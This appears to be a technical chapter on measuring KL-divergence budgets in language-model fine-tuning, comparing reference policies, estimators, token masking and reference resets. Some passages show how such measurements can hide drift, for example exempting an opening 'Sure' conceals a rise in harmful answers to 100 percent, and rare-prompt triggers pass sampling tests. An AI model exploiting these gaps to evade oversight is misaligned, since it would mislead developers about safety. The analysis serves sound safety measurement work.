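A developer who has decided how to treat format drift still has to turn that decision into a number, and different procedures give very different numbers for the same policy. Take the earlier medical example, in which 30 percent of chat-format answers and 5 percent of plain-text answers give false reassurance. The base model uses chat format 1 percent of the time and the SFT model 99 percent. Suppose optimization produces a policy that always uses chat format and gives false reassurance 60 percent of the time, up from 5.25 percent for the base model. Suppose, too, that this policy and the SFT model always end their answers with an end-of-turn marker, which the base model would produce at that point one time in a million.

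| What the developer counts | Divergence of the final policy |
|---|---|
| Everything, from the base model | 18.6 nats |
| Everything, from the SFT model | 0.20 nats |
| Everything, from a base model that a prompt has put into chat format | 0.19 nats |
| Everything except the opening words, from the SFT model, if those words settle both format and advice | 0 |
| Only whether the answer gives false reassurance, from the base model | 1.12 nats |

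### Counting everything from the base model

The strictest procedure measures KL(π ‖ base). An exact calculation would need a sum over every possible response, so developers estimate it from samples:

1. Draw responses from the new policy to a representative set of prompts.
2. At each token, subtract the base model's log probability from the new policy's, giving both models the same preceding text.
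3. Add up the differences within each response, then average the totals over all responses.

This needs only one pass of the base model over each response. If the per-response totals have a standard deviation of 10 nats, the mean over 1,000 responses has a standard error of about 0.3 nats.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) calls this estimator K1 and compares it with a popular alternative, K3. If r is the base model's probability of a token divided by the new policy's, K3 replaces each difference with r − 1 − log r, which is never negative and usually varies less between samples. K3 has the same average as K1 because r averages 1 under the new policy. For the end-of-turn marker, however, K1 gives 13.8 nats and K3 gives 12.8. The missing nat comes from tokens that the new policy almost never produces, where r is very large. An ordinary sample contains none of these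 tokens, so K3 tends to understate the divergence by about a nat for every marker that the policy has made nearly certain.

The marker can also make the KL total infinite. Developers often add turn markers to the vocabulary after pretraining, and a base model whose vocabulary lacks the marker gives it zero probability. If the vocabulary has an unused slot for the marker, its probability depends on the arbitrary values of untrained weights. Markers around the user's question don't count directly because they belong to the prompt, but an unfamiliar symbol there can disturb the base model's predictions throughout the answer and inflate the total.

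This procedure limits how far any behaviour can rise above its rate in the base model, but making room for the marker can remove that protection. With a budget large enough for the marker's 13.8 nats, any behaviour that the base model shows at least once in a million samples could appear in every sample.

Developers can partly fix this by treating every way of ending a response as the same event, whether it is a special marker or a blank line followed by a new speaker's name. The bounds still hold for anything that doesn't depend on which symbol ended the response. If the base model stops in the same places, the total in the example falls from 18.6 to 4.8 nats, most of which comes from the chat format.

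### Starting at the SFT model and testing it

Developers currently measure KL(π ‖ SFT), which is 0.20 nats in the example. This measurement leaves out the rise in false reassurance during fine-tuning, so they also have to test the SFT model.

The *rule of three* gives the number of samples needed to bound the rate of a rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs at rate q, the chance of seeing none of it in n independent samples is (1 − q)^n, or about exp(−nq). That chance falls to 5 percent when nq = log 20, which is about 3. After n samples without the behaviour, a developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million such samples.

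Three million responses at 200 tokens each come to 600 million tokens, and something has to judge every response. An automatic judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000 would leave people with about 3,000 to read. A judge that misses half the bad responses doubles the number of samples needed. A single confirmed bad response raises the number needed from 3 million to about 4.7 million. Testing for 20 behaviours, with 95 percent confidence in all the results together, takes about 6 million responses.

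The value of such a large test depends on how the developer then optimizes. Suppose the aim is to keep a behaviour below 1 percent of responses. If 3,000 clean samples put its rate below one in a thousand, the general bound allows a budget of 0.014 nats. With 3 million clean samples the budget is 0.082 nats, so a thousand times more testing allows only about six times more divergence. The larger test helps much more with best-of-n, which multiplies a rate by at most n. With n = 1,000, the larger test caps the behaviour at 0.1 percent, while the smaller one gives no useful cap.

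The result also applies only to the kind of prompts tested. Three million responses to the same 1,000 prompts are weak evidence about any other prompt. A model that always misbehaves on one prompt in 10 million has a 74 percent chance of producing 3 million clean samples. It should pass, because its average rate is below one in a million, but a user who knows such a prompt can trigger the behaviour every time.

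### Prompting the base model into dialogue format

A developer can keep the base model as the reference policy but give it a prompt with instructions and a few example conversations. The policy sees only the user's question when it answers, and the base model scores that answer with the prompt included. Any format that the examples make likely then adds little to the divergence. If three examples end with the same marker and the base model therefore assigns it a 90 percent probability, the marker adds 0.1 nats, compared with 13.8 without the examples.

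The procedure takes little extra compute because the developer can process the examples once and reuse the result. It also needs no list of format tokens. URIAL's high ratings suggest that a prompted base model can be a realistic reference for general chat, but its low maths scores mean that much of what fine-tuning adds in maths would still count against the budget.

The weakness of this procedure is that the prompt can change content as well as format. In the medical example, the chat prompt raises the rate of false reassurance to 30 percent, so the procedure counts only the further rise to 60 percent, which is 0.19 nats. The prompted base model therefore needs the same tests as an SFT model.

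The developer also chooses the prompt, and might pick the one that gives the lowest divergence. A simple defence is to write several prompts before training and average the probabilities of the whole response under each one, which leaves no prompt to choose afterwards. With m prompts, this average is at least 1/m of the probability under any one of them, so the divergence is at most log m higher than under the best single prompt, or 2.1 nats for eight prompts.

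### Exempting chosen tokens

Another way to exempt format is to leave certain tokens out of the KL sum or give them less weight. Several recent training methods vary the KL penalty by token, though they were designed to improve exploration or shorten answers rather than to separate format from content.

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used RL to teach it eight-digit addition. Success depended on a few *critical tokens*, where the model had to handle a longer number than it had seen before. If it got one of these wrong, its final answer was always wrong. The original model was unusually uncertain at these tokens, so they multiplied each token's KL term by

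[(H_max − H)/H_max]^k.

H is the entropy of the original model's prediction, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly, and H_max is the highest possible entropy. With 100 possible characters and k = 10, a token would get about a fifth of the normal penalty if the original model split its probability equally between two options. The new penalty worked significantly better than the standard one, under which the probabilities of the critical tokens often moved back towards their original values.

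Two more methods use entropy to decide where the penalty applies. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) holds low-entropy tokens, which are mostly facts and word endings, near their original probabilities and constrains reasoning tokens less. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) concentrates the penalty on low-entropy tokens to keep the model from losing variety. Constraining the words that spell out a fact may not protect the content, because those words may be predictable only after an earlier, uncertain word has determined which fact will follow.

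The masked KL penalties of 2026 have other purposes. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses one to shorten reasoning. The method scores each token's log probability against the average for its response, labels the highest-scoring stretches "core", and treats the rest as redundant. When a response exceeds its length limit, the method removes the KL penalty from the redundant tokens and adds a term that discourages them. On four sets of maths problems, this cut an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average response from 6,252 to 1,476 tokens, while average accuracy went from 61.9 to 62.7 percent. The same word could be core in one place and redundant in another. In one response, an early "Wait" introduced a useful correction, while a late one reopened a settled step and wasted about 700 tokens.

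Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, altered supervised fine-tuning so that a later RL stage would have more varied responses to explore. They stopped training the model to imitate the tokens with the highest entropy or the largest KL divergence from the reference. The model's predictions for those tokens drifted anyway, because training on the other tokens changed shared weights. They then added a KL penalty on only the masked tokens, rather than exempting them.

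Exempting a token is risky because later tokens depend on it. Suppose a reference policy answers a harmful request with "Sorry" and a refusal 999 times in 1,000, and with "Sure" and full instructions once. A new policy that always starts with "Sure" and gives the instructions has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference. All of it comes from the first word, because after "Sure" the reference policy would have written the instructions too. If the developer exempts the opening as tone, the recorded divergence is zero, although harmful answers have risen from 0.1 to 100 percent.

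If the text so far determines whether the next token is exempt, then by the chain rule the masked total equals the new policy's divergence from a hybrid policy, which chooses exempt tokens as the new policy does and all other tokens as the reference policy does. Both bounds hold if the developer measures error and bad behaviour in the hybrid, but in the example the hybrid already gives harmful instructions every time. Reducing a token's weight is safer than exempting it, because if no weight is below one fifth, the full divergence is at most five times the weighted total.

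Even exempting only the decision to end a response excludes too much. A policy that always stopped immediately would have zero recorded divergence, as would one that always stopped just before a warning. Merging the different symbols for "end of response" avoids this, because a change in where the response ends still counts.

A KL budget that counts every token can also give little weight to short decisions with large effects. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) divides reasoning into passages of roughly 100 to 500 tokens, each followed by a one-token decision to stop or try again. If the log ratios are similar in size across tokens, a 100-token passage receives about a hundred times the penalty of the decision that follows it.

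Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, found that training can fail through such a short span. They studied RL that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Accuracy often rose and then fell sharply as the models came to give the same final answer to different problems. Keeping the reward from acting directly on the answer tokens made training stable. A developer could similarly block the reward's direct effect on headings and list markers while still counting their drift. Liu and Sun's results with masked tokens suggest that this would reduce format drift without stopping it.

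### Stripping format and measuring the rest

Mathematically, comparing content alone is the better choice. A developer can collect responses from both models, remove the layout and stock phrases, and estimate the KL divergence between what remains. The usual sum of log ratios no longer works, because the same content could have appeared in too many formats to add up all their probabilities.

One method is to sort the stripped responses into categories and compare the frequencies, which gives the 1.12 nats in the example. Another uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any function h of the stripped response, the KL is at least the average of h under the new policy minus the log of the average of exp(h) under the reference policy. A classifier trained to tell the two models' stripped responses apart can supply h. The better it separates them, the closer this lower bound comes to the true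 KL.

Both methods can only put a lower bound on how far content has moved. A classifier may miss a difference that a better one would find. Categories can hide changes that cancel out. If a model stops falsely reassuring people with headaches and starts falsely reassuring just as many with chest pain, the count of false reassurances stays the same. Stripping too much can also hide a change, for instance when a program removes "I'm not sure, but" as a stock phrase.

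The number of samples also limits how large a divergence the developer can show. Suppose the new policy always does something that the reference policy did in none of N samples. By the rule of three, the reference policy's rate could still be as high as 3/N, so the developer can claim with 95 percent confidence only that the divergence is at least log(N/3) nats. With 3,000 samples, that bound is 6.9 nats, even if the true divergence is much larger.

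A figure of this kind works well as a warning, since a large value proves that the drift is not all format. It can't count as the amount spent from a budget, because the bounds are guaranteed only for a divergence at least as large as the true one. The full KL divergence is a safe upper limit, so the developer in the example knows only that content has moved by between 1.12 and 18.6 nats, or by between 1.12 and 4.8 nats after merging the end markers.

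### Training without a KL penalty

Developers who train on human preferences usually keep a KL penalty, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Practice varies much more when a program checks the answers, as in most recent training on maths and code.

Some of these developers drop the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes the usual reason, which is that models naturally move far from their starting point when they learn to reason at length. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since expanded to cover later work, lists what such methods rely on instead, including *clipping*, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one round of training. Clipping does not limit the total change across rounds, so with the 40 percent upper limit in NVIDIA's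 experiments, 41 successive increases could take a token from one in a million to near certainty.

Dropping the penalty is easier to defend when the reward comes from a reliable checker, because the model has fewer errors to exploit. But dropping the penalty also removes the cap on rare behaviour, and even a perfect maths checker does not prevent changes in how the model answers medical questions.

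Training without a KL penalty can also make the reward itself collapse. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue, scored by a learned reward model, and on code, scored by automatic tests. With an ordinary KL penalty, divergence soon levelled off and the reward stopped improving. Without one, the reward rose and then collapsed as divergence rose sharply. In their method, the original model lightly corrects the policy's responses, and the policy trains on the corrections that score higher than its own version. With this method, divergence and reward rose together throughout training.

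On code, a version of this method also beat a strong baseline on separate tests, with an average relative improvement of 30.8 percent. The dialogue result is harder to interpret because a learned reward can also keep rising with divergence during overoptimization, and distinguishing that from real improvement requires measuring true utility. The reward model also determined which corrections the policy could learn from.

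### When the penalty limits something else

A KL term in a training run may not limit the divergence its formula names. GRPO, the most widely used family of algorithms for training against checkers, usually puts K3 directly into the loss. Shah and colleagues show that the resulting gradient at each token is proportional to the average of −∇log π under the reference policy. This is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), not of the intended KL(π ‖ π_ref). Because KL(π_ref ‖ π) barely increases when the policy adds new behaviour, the penalty is weakest against the kind of change that a safety budget should catch.

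Putting K1 into the loss is worse because the term does nothing on average. Its gradient is the average of ∇log π under π, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. Subtracting K1 from the reward gives the right gradient when the model trains on its own fresh responses. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, this version outperformed those with wrong gradients, both on the training task and on others.

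The reference policy may not be a fixed starting point. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), which trained models from scratch in its controlled experiments, the GRPO baseline has a KL term that measures divergence from the policy that produced the latest batch of responses. Removing this term made the baseline collapse when the reward came only at the end of each response. The term limited the size of each step, but not the total distance from the starting policy.

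### Starting RL from a base model

Some developers skip supervised fine-tuning and run RL directly on a base model, as Ye and colleagues did with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They gave one point for putting the answer in a recognizable box and up to one more for agreeing with the model's other answers, so formatting was worth as much reward as unanimous agreement.

If a run starts reinforcement learning directly from a base model and measures KL from that starting point, the base model is the reference policy by default, and all the format the model learns counts against the budget. The main argument for exempting format learned in supervised fine-tuning is that imitation does not search for proxy reward. That argument no longer applies here, because the model learns its format in the same stage as it optimizes its reward, and it may learn the format because doing so increases the reward.

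### Resetting the reference policy

In a method called ProRL, NVIDIA's researchers kept a KL penalty but repeatedly changed the reference policy from which they measured it. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and trained it on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. As training went on, the KL penalty came to dominate the objective and the policy improved more slowly. They then replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy being trained and reset the optimizer state. They did this several times over eight successive runs, usually after progress stalled or test scores fell.

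Performance on programming problems had dropped sharply, but it recovered after one reset. By the end of training, the model had gained 14.7 percent on maths, 13.9 percent on coding and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from following the requested format, since the original model had often put its answers in a box when the instructions asked for answer tags.

*Scaling Up RL* presents resets as a way to allow more movement, so a low KL reading late in training doesn't measure the distance from the original model. The KL penalty was also very weak, with a weight of 0.0001. If the developer sums the KL over a whole response, moving 100 nats lowers the reward by 0.01 points, while a correct maths answer adds 1 point. During one run the model began repeating its answers and failing to stop. The researchers dealt with this format fault by adding a separate penalty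 for responses that did not end properly.

KL divergences from separate runs don't add up to the total divergence when the reference policy is reset between them. To apply a KL budget across resets, developers have to keep a copy of the original reference policy and measure the final policy's divergence from it directly. This measurement takes little compute, but the result may be far above any budget that gives a useful guarantee.

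Training software often averages KL over tokens, while the bounds apply to whole responses. An average of 0.01 nats per token looks negligible, but it adds up to about 63 nats over 6,252 tokens, the average response length of the Qwen model that Zeng and colleagues started with.
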